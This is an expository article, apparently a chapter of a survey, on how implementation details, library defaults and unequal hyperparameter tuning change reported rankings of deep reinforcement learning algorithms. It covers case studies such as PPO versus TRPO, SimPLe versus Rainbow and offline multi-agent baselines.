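"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimates how likely a run of a newer algorithm is to beat a run of an older one on a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Two equal algorithms would get 50%. Several published improvements got only 50% to 70%, and UCB-DrAC had just a 40% to 50% chance of improving on PLR, another training method for these games. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies similar to the MuJoCo tasks, most algorithms did not consistently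 rank above the ones their papers had reported beating.

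## Different programs under the same algorithm name

Two programs can share a name and a set of update equations and still learn differently, even with many seeds, because the equations leave many decisions to the programmer, such as whether to rescale the network's inputs, what weights to start from, and what to do when an episode runs out of time. Papers often leave these decisions out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a list of 37 such details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

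If the published equations define an algorithm, two programs that follow them are both PPO, and any gap in their scores comes from something other than PPO. If the details count too, they are two algorithms with one name. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the second view and treats the implementation as part of the algorithm. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, asks researchers to state exactly how their code maps onto their equations. For rankings, the definition matters less than whether both sides of a comparison get the same details. If only the new algorithm has them, its lead may have little to do with the idea in the paper's title. (Papers on multi-agent learning have the further problem of ambiguous baseline names.)

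### How a small detail changes learning

Observation normalisation is a typical example. A simulated robot's observation mixes joint angles of around 1 with speeds that may be around 10. Many PPO programs pass their inputs through tanh units, whose S-shaped output curve is steep near zero and flat further out. The curve is about a hundred times flatter at an input of 3 than at 0, so a unit with large inputs barely reacts to changes in them and barely learns. Normalisation subtracts each input's running average and divides by its running standard deviation, which keeps most inputs on the steep part of the curve.

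Value clipping affects the second network in PPO, which estimates the return the agent can still expect. Without clipping, the program moves this estimate towards a target by reducing the squared error. With clipping, it also computes the error for a copy of the estimate that can move at most ε from the old value, and uses the larger of the two errors. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the target is 14 and ε is 0.2. When the new estimate reaches 10.5, the clipped estimate is held at 10.2, so the plain error is 3.5² = 12.25 and the clipped error is 3.8² = 14.44. The larger error no longer depends on the new estimate, so learning on that example stops until the next round. A limit of 0.2 per round does little harm if returns are around 1 but is very tight if they are in the thousands, so the effect of value clipping depends on whether the program also rescales rewards.

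Time limits cause a less visible problem. An episode can end because the robot falls and can earn no more reward, or because time runs out while the robot could still continue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the treatment of these two endings the most consequential implementation detail. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and the discount factor is 0.99, so a robot that stays upright has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. At the last step before the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1. Each estimate feeds into the estimate for the step before, so the error spreads backwards through the episode.

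A single Atari screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so most programs give the network a stack of four screens. They also repeat each action for four frames. Castro found that changing either number has a large effect on DQN's scores. Ending the training episode whenever the player loses a life also has a large effect. If the episode ends there, the agent learns that losing a life forfeits all future reward, and if the game continues, it learns that losing a life forfeits much less. This option is off by default in Dopamine and in Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks, but on in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, two popular libraries of algorithms. Someone who compares a DQN from one library with a new algorithm from another may be training them on different tasks without knowing it.

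### Early comparisons of codebases

Researchers began to document the problem in 2017. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) collects the scores that different papers had reported for TRPO and DDPG as baselines. On HalfCheetah, one paper reported a highest average return of 2,889 for TRPO after about 10,000 episodes, while runs of the original program had reached 4,855 after about 12,500. A new algorithm that scored 4,000 would have beaten TRPO if compared with the first figure but not the second.

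Having the code did not settle which baseline score was right. Islam and colleagues ran the DDPG program from a paper that reported a top average return of 7,490 on HalfCheetah. Their best was 4,461, even though they tuned the settings and trained for about four times as many episodes. On Hopper they reached 1,642, compared with the published 2,604.

Henderson and colleagues then compared three programs for TRPO and three for DDPG, using the same hyperparameters. The table gives the average return over five runs and its standard error, for policy networks with two layers of 64 units. OpenAI Baselines, rllab and rllab++ are code libraries.

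| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

No TRPO program is best on both tasks. The Baselines version comes first on Hopper and last on HalfCheetah.

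The ranking of the two algorithms varies less between programs than their scores do. Each task allows nine pairings of a TRPO program with a DDPG program. DDPG leads in eight of the nine on HalfCheetah, TRPO leads in eight of the nine on Hopper, and both exceptions are within the noise. The size of the lead depends heavily on which programs are compared, with DDPG's lead on HalfCheetah ranging from about 4,000 points to below zero.

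When algorithms have similar scores, their ranking is more likely to depend on which implementations are compared. In the same experiments, PPO from OpenAI Baselines scored 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah. It led the Baselines version of TRPO by about 2,000 points, but it led the original TRPO code by only 262, less than the standard error of the difference. A researcher comparing PPO with TRPO could therefore report a large improvement or no clear improvement, depending on which TRPO code they used.

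The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the code. The rllab version of TRPO estimates values with a simple linear function because the library offered no neural network for this, and in one set of learning curves two of the TRPO programs used larger batches than the third. In the paper's other tables, the Baselines TRPO scores more than 1,000 points on HalfCheetah, so the score of 205 may be unusually low.

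### How much of PPO's lead came from its equations

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, worked out how much of PPO's well-known lead over TRPO came from such implementation details. PPO was developed as a refinement of TRPO, and its reputation rested on its higher scores, which most researchers attributed to its clipping rule.

Both algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the others. A large change is risky, because the data come from the old policy and say little about a very different one. TRPO limits the average distance between the old and new policies directly. PPO uses the ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of an action, and the action's advantage A, which measures how much better than expected the action was. It maximises the average of

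min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, an action has an advantage of 10, and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3, so the first term is 13 and the second is 12. PPO uses 12, and raising the probability further gains nothing. For an action with a negative advantage, the incentive stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

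The standard PPO program, from OpenAI Baselines, also contains nine additions that the PPO paper mentions only in passing or not at all:

- value clipping
- reward scaling, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards
- a special scheme for the starting weights (orthogonal initialisation)
- a learning rate that shrinks during training on some tasks
- reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards
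- observation normalisation
- observation clipping
- tanh units in the networks
- a cap on the overall size of each update to the weights

None of these depends on PPO's equations, and most would work just as well in TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues first tested all 16 on/off combinations of the top four on Humanoid and Walker2d, tuning the learning rate for each. Reward scaling, the starting weights and the shrinking learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three.

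They then built the missing versions of both algorithms. PPO-M is PPO without the additions, TRPO+ is TRPO with them, and PPO-NoClip keeps the additions but drops the clipping rule. Each score is an average over at least 80 trained agents, so seed noise is small.

| Program | Clipping rule | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
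| PPO-M | Yes | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | No | Chosen by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | No | Chosen by search | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The next table shows PPO's lead over TRPO when only PPO has the additions, when both have them, and when neither does. The margins are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the paper's intervals for each score.

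| PPO's lead over TRPO | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only PPO has the additions | 501 ± 158 | 470 ± 153 | 220 ± 23 |
| Both have them | 242 ± 154 | 47 ± 147 | −224 ± 56 |
| Neither has them | −56 ± 155 | 99 ± 165 | 88 ± 22 |

The first row shows the usual comparison, in which PPO wins clearly on all three tasks. PPO keeps a smaller but clear lead in two of the six comparisons on equal terms, the gap disappears in three, and the order reverses in one. When both algorithms have the additions, PPO keeps about half of its lead on Walker2d and a tenth on Hopper, while on Humanoid TRPO+ wins by as much as PPO did in the usual comparison.

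These intervals don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect when both have the same additions. Three of the six differences are clearly not zero, and some favor PPO while others favor TRPO. The evidence better supports the claim that the additions matter more than the choice of algorithm. On each task, the largest effect of the additions was two to four times the largest effect of switching algorithms.

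The Humanoid reversal may come partly from extra tuning of TRPO+. TRPO+ got its additions through a search over many combinations, whereas PPO used the fixed set from OpenAI Baselines. TRPO+ also had a schedule for loosening or tightening its limit on policy changes.

PPO-NoClip had the same tuning advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises the result as PPO performing indistinguishably without clipping. That holds on Humanoid, but on Walker2d PPO-NoClip scored 425 points lower than PPO, well outside the margin of error. PPO-NoClip keeps the additions, and it beat PPO-M, which clips but lacks them, on all three tasks.

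Clipping does not enforce its limit on the ratio ρ. The ratio starts at 1 in every round, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large. After an overshoot, clipping only removes the incentive to go further and does not pull the policy back. Engstrom and colleagues measured the largest ratios during training and found that PPO regularly exceeded its own limit, with and without the additions. The additions changed how the algorithm worked as well as its score. The average distance between successive policies stayed under control in both versions, but it kept growing in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

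### More than fifty choices in one program

Comparing programs from different libraries mixes the effects of dozens of differences. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues wrote one program with more than 50 switchable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They sorted the choices into eight groups, randomly varied the choices in one group at a time, and kept the rest close to PPO's default settings. For each option, they reported the score that the top 5% of configurations reached, roughly what a researcher would get by trying 20 random settings and keeping the best.

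Some details that papers rarely mention mattered a great deal. Observation normalisation was crucial on every task except Hopper. Shrinking the starting weights in the last layer of the policy network raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. With small weights, the untrained agent makes similar small movements whatever it observes.

Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly harmful on Walker2d. Value clipping, which the standard PPO program includes, lowered scores at every threshold tested. Handling time limits correctly made no difference, probably because episodes in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so incorrect handling gives a wrong target to at most one step in 1,000. In a task with a 50-step limit, the share would be one in 50.

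The same experiments show that the update rule matters too. When Andrychowicz and colleagues changed only the update rule, PPO's did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When they gave each rule its own best settings, PPO's still did best on the two hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid. They did not test TRPO's rule, so the result does not contradict the finding that PPO and TRPO perform similarly. The surrounding settings came from PPO, which may have favoured its rule. But simpler rules that put no limit on policy changes did worse on all five tasks, so that part of the published ranking holds when the rules are compared in shared code.

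### Five PPO programs on 56 games

By the 2020s most researchers took their baselines from public libraries instead of writing their own. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identified 23 papers that treated different programs for the same algorithm as interchangeable. Some used a library's version in place of the original, and others switched libraries between experiments.

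Hundal and colleagues tested the assumption with differential testing, a method from software engineering. A tester gives two programs the same input, and if the outputs differ, the programs behave differently. Learning programs give different outputs even when nothing is wrong, so they used confidence intervals to compare sets of runs instead of comparing single outputs.

A pilot study with five DQN programs on three Atari games had already found differences. DQN explores by taking random actions, which become less frequent as training goes on. Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine waits. At the start of a game, before there are four screens to stack, Stable Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of the first screen and Dopamine fills it with zeros.

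The main study covered PPO in OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues used the same hyperparameters in all five and trained each program five times on each of 56 Atari games, for 1,400 runs. They counted a run as superhuman if its average score over the last 100 training episodes beat that of a professional human tester. Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman in 50% of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in less than 15%. A new algorithm that was superhuman in 30% of runs would look much better or much worse than PPO, depending on which library's PPO it was compared with.

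The three good programs performed similarly across all the games combined, but their scores differed significantly in nine games. A default setting outside PPO caused the difference in three of them. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL end an Atari episode after 108,000 frames, while the older task collection that Baselines uses allows longer episodes. Hundal and colleagues set the same limit for Baselines and ran it again.

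| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, default limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |

On Atlantis, Baselines' score went from more than double the other two to slightly below both. Longer episodes leave more time to collect points, so part of Baselines' original lead may reflect how the runs were scored rather than what the agents learned.

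The gaps in the other six games remain unexplained. Hundal and colleagues switched off the programs' limits on update size and Baselines' averaging of updates over several processes in turn, and found the same gaps each time, which ruled out both as causes. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to differences in value clipping and the handling of time limits, but nobody has yet tested whether these cause the gaps.

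Some of the six differences may also be due to chance. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, about three would show a significant difference even if the programs were identical. After the fix, only ChopperCommand's difference remains significant under a strict correction for that many tests. Baselines scores about 900 points in that game, while the other two programs score above 5,500.

### A tuning study repeated with other code

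Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the library can alter a published conclusion. Using the DDPG program from Stable Baselines3, they repeated three HalfCheetah experiments from a study by Islam and colleagues that had recommended settings for DDPG.

| Setting | Finding in 2017 | Finding with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy network | Layers of 400 and 300 units beat both smaller networks | On a par with one smaller network, better than the other |
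| Reward scale | Unscaled rewards beat scaled ones | No clear difference |
| Batch size | 128 beat 64 and 32 | 128 beat 64 and 32 |

Two of the three conclusions changed, each because a clear winner became one of several equals. The paper describes these conclusions as flipped, but the gaps disappeared rather than reversed. Both conclusions concern the settings of a single algorithm, DDPG, so they show that tuning advice may not carry over to another library. They don't show that DDPG would change places with a rival algorithm.

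Even the disappearance of the gaps is uncertain, because both studies used five runs per setting, which is usually too few to detect a difference as large as the run-to-run spread. The networks may also differ, since Islam and colleagues describe one of the smaller ones as having two layers of 64 units and Hundal and colleagues tested two layers of 100. The replication shows that a reader who followed the 2017 advice in a different library might gain nothing from it, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the code.

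### Are bad implementations just user error?

The low Tianshou and RLlib scores should not count against PPO as an algorithm, because user error in configuring it may explain them. The Tianshou result partly supports this explanation, since the library's developers traced the low scores to a misleading code example in their own repository. Hundal and colleagues concede that a configuration mistake could also explain some of the RLlib results.

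Faults in an implementation count against published comparisons that use it as the baseline. Hundal and colleagues followed the libraries' own examples closely, as most users would, and still ended up with a weak PPO. Researchers whose algorithm beat it would report a real difference between two programs but attribute it to the wrong cause. Some faults are also outside the user's control. RLlib's developers confirmed an inconsistency in their version of SAC, but it was still there about a year after Hundal and colleagues had found it. Faults can also occur outside the algorithm's code. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five recurring defects in the rewards, simulated environments and inputs of EV charging benchmarks. These defects can bias a comparison without causing any visible failure.

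User error also can't explain the PPO and TRPO results. The additions in the official PPO program worked as intended, but the TRPO program didn't have them. Likewise, it is fine either to end an Atari episode when a life is lost or to continue it, as long as both algorithms follow the same rule.

Henderson and colleagues recommend checking that a new version of a baseline matches the results of the original code before comparing anything with it. This would have caught the weak RLlib and Tianshou programs, but checking only the overall score would have missed the difference on Atlantis, because the overall scores of the three good programs agreed.

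Rankings can be fairly stable across libraries that are considered reliable. Janssens (2025), in the master's thesis *How Stable are Baselines*, ran PPO, SAC and TD3 from Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each. Compared with the scores in the original papers, 38.9% of the results were similar, 31.5% were worse and 29.6% were better, although the newer version of the simulator may explain some of the differences. The libraries' code differed in many places. For instance, when TD3 or SAC trains on several copies of a task in parallel, Stable Baselines3 counts the steps in every copy towards the total, while CleanRL counts one step for all the copies together. With four copies, CleanRL's agent therefore gets four times as much data for the same nominal training length.

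Despite this, when Janssens gave all the libraries the same hyperparameters, the three algorithms mostly kept the same order across libraries. Most of the exceptions were on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own default settings, the order arguably changed in half of the experiments. Janssens judged this from plots rather than by counting reversed pairs, so the proportion is rough. But it suggests that a library's default settings can change a ranking more than the remaining differences in its code.

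## Unequal tuning and weak baselines

Default settings can change a ranking because a poor value for almost any hyperparameter can lower an algorithm's score. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) trained PPO, DQN and SAC with different values of 7 to 11 hyperparameters each. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

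Researchers who introduce an algorithm tune its settings, but they often run the baseline with settings from an older paper. Part of the new algorithm's lead then comes from the tuning.

### Four rules for a fair budget

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a baseline strong if researchers tuned it with at least as much care and compute as the new method. Researchers can't measure care directly, so a usable rule has to hold something else equal. There are at least four candidates, and the choice between them can change the rankings.

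The simplest way to equalise tuning is to give every algorithm the same number of trials, where a trial is one hyperparameter setting. This favours algorithms with few hyperparameters. With three values for each, two hyperparameters have 9 combinations and seven have 2,187. That may be fair, since users have to tune the algorithm too. But the number of trials is a poor measure of how well an algorithm was tuned. The published settings of IDAAC, an algorithm for the Procgen games, came from a hand search that took 810 runs. Eimer and colleagues retuned it with DEHB, an automatic tool that tests many settings in short runs and continues only with the promising ones. With a budget of either 16 or 64 full runs, DEHB found settings that ranked slightly ahead of the published ones on average over three games.

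Equal compute gives every algorithm the same total computing time, so researchers can try many settings of a fast algorithm but only a few of a slow one. This suits a researcher who pays for processors by the hour. It matters less in robotics, where real experience is scarce and computing time is comparatively plentiful.

Running every algorithm with its default settings requires no extra work and keeps the baseline's scores comparable between papers. However, this works only if the new test resembles the tasks the defaults were chosen for.

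The last option is to compare the best score each algorithm can achieve. No experiment can establish that score for certain, because a better setting may lie outside the range searched. It is also the wrong measure for someone who can run only five tuning trials.

A budget curve shows the best score a researcher can expect after trying n random settings, for every n, so algorithms can be compared without choosing a single number of trials. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) plots these curves for several variants of SAC and some other algorithms. On tasks with continuous actions, one variant leads at every budget. On tasks with discrete actions, such as button presses, many of the curves overlap almost completely, and PQN gains the most from extra trials.

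### Fifty trials against one

Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and every setting gets so many seeds that its score is exact. Across all the settings someone might try, each algorithm's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The new algorithm's reported score is the best of 50 random trials, which is 82.5 on average. The table shows what happens when the baseline gets fewer trials.

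| Trials for the baseline | Baseline's expected best score | New algorithm's expected lead | Chance that the new algorithm leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 22.5 | 98% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 10.9 | 91% |
| 10 | 75.4 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 25 | 79.7 | 2.8 | 67% |
| 50 | 82.5 | 0 | 50% |

The last column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If the baseline gets m trials, each of the 50 + m settings is equally likely to be the best, so the new algorithm wins with probability 50/(50 + m).

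A rerun with a thousand seeds would confirm this lead because, unlike the lucky winner of a noisy search, the winning setting really is better than the baseline's. Only retuning the baseline would show that the algorithms are equal. Unequal tuning can even hide a better baseline. If the baseline scored 10 points higher at every setting, it would still get only 70 with one trial, against 82.5 for the other algorithm.

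Real defaults are better than random settings because somebody has already tuned them. If the default beats 90% of all settings on the new task, it scores 72.8, and 50 random trials will still find a better setting 99.5% of the time. But giving the baseline only ten trials instead of one removes about two-thirds of the other algorithm's lead.

### SimPLe against Rainbow

In the best-documented case of a badly tuned baseline, the researchers had tuned it. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, wanted to show that an agent needs less experience if it learns how the game works. Their algorithm, SimPLe, plays the real game for 6,400 steps, trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, and trains a PPO policy inside that network. It repeats the cycle 15 times. By the end, the agent has taken 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2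 million in the simulated one.

"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" reported that SimPLe learned from less data than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score.

They searched over five Rainbow hyperparameters with two to four values each, which makes 96 combinations if they tried them all. For each combination, they trained five agents on Pong for a million steps. The best settings were essentially Rainbow's existing ones, which its creators had chosen for runs of 50 million steps.

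A million steps is ten times the length of the actual comparison, and the extra length hid an important weakness. With the winning settings, Rainbow collects 20,000 steps of experience before it starts to learn, which is 2% of a million steps but 20% of 100,000.

Pong was also a bad choice of game for tuning. With those settings, Rainbow scored 20.6 out of a maximum of 21 after a million steps, so better settings could hardly have raised the score. After 100,000 steps it scored −19.5, barely above random play. Tuning on Pong at 100,000 steps would hardly have helped either, because the Rainbow settings that later beat SimPLe overall scored just −19.3 on that game.

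Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt SimPLe's lead. Rainbow learns from batches of 32 steps stored in a replay memory. For situations the agent has already been in, this memory works like a perfect model of the game because it contains what really happened. An agent that learns from an imperfect model, starting from the same situations, should therefore not learn more, provided both agents do enough learning. The argument doesn't fully cover SimPLe, whose simulated games start from real screens but continue for about 50 steps and may reach situations that aren't in the memory.

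They therefore had Rainbow learn more often from the same data. It updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, starting after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, which raises the number of updates over 100,000 steps from 20,000 to 98,400. They also computed the learning targets from the real rewards of the next 20 steps instead of the next 3, so that information about a reward reaches earlier decisions faster. Their settings table also lists a smaller network and a higher learning rate.

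The retuned Rainbow caught up with SimPLe after 70,000 steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that it finished ahead on 17 of the 26 games, with a median score about 25% higher. But their table of final scores shows Rainbow ahead on 16 games, with a median of 16.1% of human performance compared with 9.8% for SimPLe, a gap much larger than 25%.

Updating more often was the most important change tested. Going back to one update every four steps hurt more than shortening the 20-step targets. Rainbow also did significantly worse when it updated every four steps with batches of 128, which replays the same amount of stored data. So the gain came from making more updates rather than from replaying more data.

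Kaiser and colleagues later replied that this comparison used the scores from their first preprint. They had since trained SimPLe's model of the game five times longer. The table counts the games on which each algorithm has the higher published score.

| Version of SimPLe | Against Rainbow with the settings chosen on Pong | Against Rainbow with the settings for short training |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | SimPLe 23, Rainbow 3 | SimPLe 10, Rainbow 16 |
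| Longer model training | SimPLe 20, Rainbow 6 | SimPLe 13, Rainbow 13 |

With Rainbow's settings changed, SimPLe wins 13 fewer games in the first row and 7 fewer in the second. The result is a reversal or a tie depending on the version of SimPLe, but the retuned Rainbow still has a higher median score than the improved SimPLe, 16.1% to 13.4%. Neither algorithm was fully tuned, and van Hasselt and colleagues did not try to find Rainbow's best settings.

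Requiring an equal number of tuning trials would not have prevented the mistake. Rainbow got up to 96 trials, while Kaiser and colleagues describe seven configurations of SimPLe, but they ran those seven on the test games at the test length. Requiring default settings for every algorithm would have produced the same wrong result, because the search returned the defaults.

With equal compute, Rainbow could have had many more tuning trials. At about 32 milliseconds per simulated screen, one SimPLe run needs some 135 hours on a graphics processor just to generate its simulated experience. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a run of the retuned Rainbow takes two to four hours on the same type of processor, so more than 30 Rainbow runs would fit in the time of one SimPLe run. But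 extra trials on Pong at a million steps would probably have led to much the same settings.

### PPO in cooperative games

Settings that work for one agent can also fail for a team. Around 2020, many researchers thought PPO needed too much data for multi-agent tasks, and they mostly built on QMIX and MADDPG instead. QMIX estimates a value for each agent's action and combines these into a value for the team. MADDPG extends DDPG by giving the value network every agent's observations and actions.

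Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, reimplemented QMIX and MADDPG and tuned them with as large a grid search as they used for PPO. With six seeds per map, the best PPO variant matched or beat QMIX's median win rate on each of 23 StarCraft maps. Most gaps were only a few points, but on two hard maps PPO won 94% and 88% of its games, against 39% and 9% for QMIX. In six football scenarios, PPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%.

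The usual PPO settings were the problem. Researchers training a single agent commonly split each batch of experience into 32 or 64 parts and make tens of passes over it. PPO failed on every StarCraft map tested when Yu and colleagues split the batch into four parts, and it did best on 22 of the 23 maps when they didn't split it. They also reduced the number of passes to between 5 and 15. They hypothesize that large changes to each agent's policy make learning unstable for the whole team because all the agents change at once.

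The evidence against newer algorithms is weaker. The comparison with RODE, a more elaborate algorithm, uses its published scores instead of a rerun. With the same amount of training, PPO did as well or better on 10 of 14 maps, but on one of the others it won 52% of its games while RODE won 90%.

QMIX had been a weak baseline too. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) retested QMIX and several later variants that relax one of its mathematical restrictions. It used the same implementation tricks for every algorithm, whereas earlier papers had used different tricks for different algorithms. QMIX and the other value-based algorithms scored higher than in the earlier papers, and QMIX outperformed all of its variants. PPO's lead over QMIX may therefore depend on which implementation of QMIX is used.

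### Simple baselines on 47 offline datasets

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) examines 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and lists inconsistent baselines among the problems that still affect results in multi-agent research.

In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues examined five papers on offline multi-agent reinforcement learning from leading venues. Each paper introduced a new algorithm and compared it with a multi-agent version of CQL.

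CQL is a standard offline algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, which keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. With several agents, the algorithm also needs a way to share information and credit among them, and the five papers used different methods. One built on MADDPG, and others used a network that mixes the agents' values, as QMIX does. All five called the result "MACQL" or something very close to it, and only one released its full code.

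Formanek and colleagues built two versions of MACQL, one based on MADDPG and one on QMIX, and ran both on three StarCraft maps. The MADDPG version did better on one map and the QMIX version on another. A paper could therefore truthfully report that its algorithm beat MACQL, even if it would have lost to the other version.

They then tested the five papers' algorithms against simple baselines, which they trained on the original datasets with ten seeds each. The four baselines were behaviour cloning (which copies the recorded actions), two methods in which each agent learns separately, and MADDPG with CQL. They kept the hyperparameters fixed across all the datasets from each environment. On 35 of the 47 datasets, the better of two baselines matched or beat the best published result. In single-agent offline learning, Omi and colleagues found behaviour cloning much more competitive after tuning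 than published leaderboards suggest.

Since these baselines were not tuned for individual datasets, a bigger tuning budget is unlikely to explain their success. The earlier papers probably implemented their baselines poorly. Several reported low scores for MADDPG with CQL as a baseline.

The 35 datasets include ties as well as wins, so the figure combines cases where the ranking reversed with cases where the gap disappeared. Ties are easy to get with so few runs, and most of the five papers used five seeds. Even with ten seeds per side, a standard test misses a gap of one standard deviation about 45% of the time, so a clearly worse baseline would often count as a tie. Taking the better of two baselines also favors the baselines slightly, though the published score benefits in the same way because it is the highest from several algorithms.

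Formanek and colleagues copied the published algorithms' scores instead of retraining the algorithms. Some of the code was missing or broken, and they considered copying fairer than a reimplementation that might fall short of the original. To make the scores comparable, they used each paper's own version of the environment, even where it was non-standard. Two papers have incompatible datasets for the same StarCraft map. But Formanek and colleagues could not reproduce evaluation rules that the papers hadn't reported, so some of the differences in scores may come from how they were measured.

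They also could not get 70 of the datasets, because the authors had never released them or the downloads no longer worked. Two of the five papers had no usable data. The 35 out of 47 is good evidence that the claimed progress was unreliable where they could check it, but it isn't an estimate for offline multi-agent research as a whole.

### Settings that work only on the tuning seeds

Even with equal budgets, a comparison can be unfair if the new algorithm is scored on the same seeds used to tune it. To measure how large this effect can be, Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, and then retrained it with the chosen settings on ten new seeds. The score is roughly the number of steps the agent needs, so lower is better.

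| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

When DEHB tuned on one seed, the settings it found did more than four times worse on new seeds (341) than on the tuning seed (71). A researcher could therefore report 71 for a new algorithm and 341 for the baseline even if both were the same program with the same settings.

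With three tuning seeds, DEHB looked better than random search on those seeds (76 to 88), but random search was far ahead on new ones (99 to 381). Using more tuning seeds did not solve this problem for DEHB, and with ten it had trouble finding good settings because its total budget was only ten full runs.

A factor of four is not typical, since Acrobot is a small task and these are averages over a few searches with a large spread. But this overfitting also occurred on harder tasks. On the Procgen game Bigfish, the settings from another tuning tool, PB2, did about five times worse on new seeds.

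### Whether good settings carry over

Running every algorithm with its default settings assumes that settings chosen under one set of conditions work under another. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this assumption with 108,000 training runs. They varied 12 hyperparameters for two agents on 26 Atari games, with five seeds each. The agents were DER, a version of Rainbow that van Hasselt and colleagues had tuned for short training, and DrQ(ε), a relative of DQN. They trained both agents for 100,000 steps and for ten million steps (40 million frames).

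To measure how well a hyperparameter carries over, they rank its possible values by performance under each condition and see how far each value moves. Suppose three values rank 1, 2, 3 in one condition and 3, 2, 1 in another. The values move by 2, 0 and 2 places out of a possible 2, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. A score of 0 means the order never changes. Values with overlapping results share a rank, so small random differences don't count as moves.

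Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with all scores below 0.5, but mostly did not carry over from short to long training. How often the agent updates its network was one of the two hyperparameters that most needed retuning, which fits what happened to Rainbow in the comparison with SimPLe. Settings carried over worst between games. The batch sizes that worked best on Kangaroo were among the worst on Gopher, and vice versa.

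The result for agents may be too optimistic, because DER and DrQ(ε) are closely related. It doesn't show that settings for DQN would suit an algorithm as different as PPO. The result for games is a problem for the common practice of tuning on three to five games and testing on the full suite, even when every algorithm is tuned the same way.

### The case for leaving baselines alone

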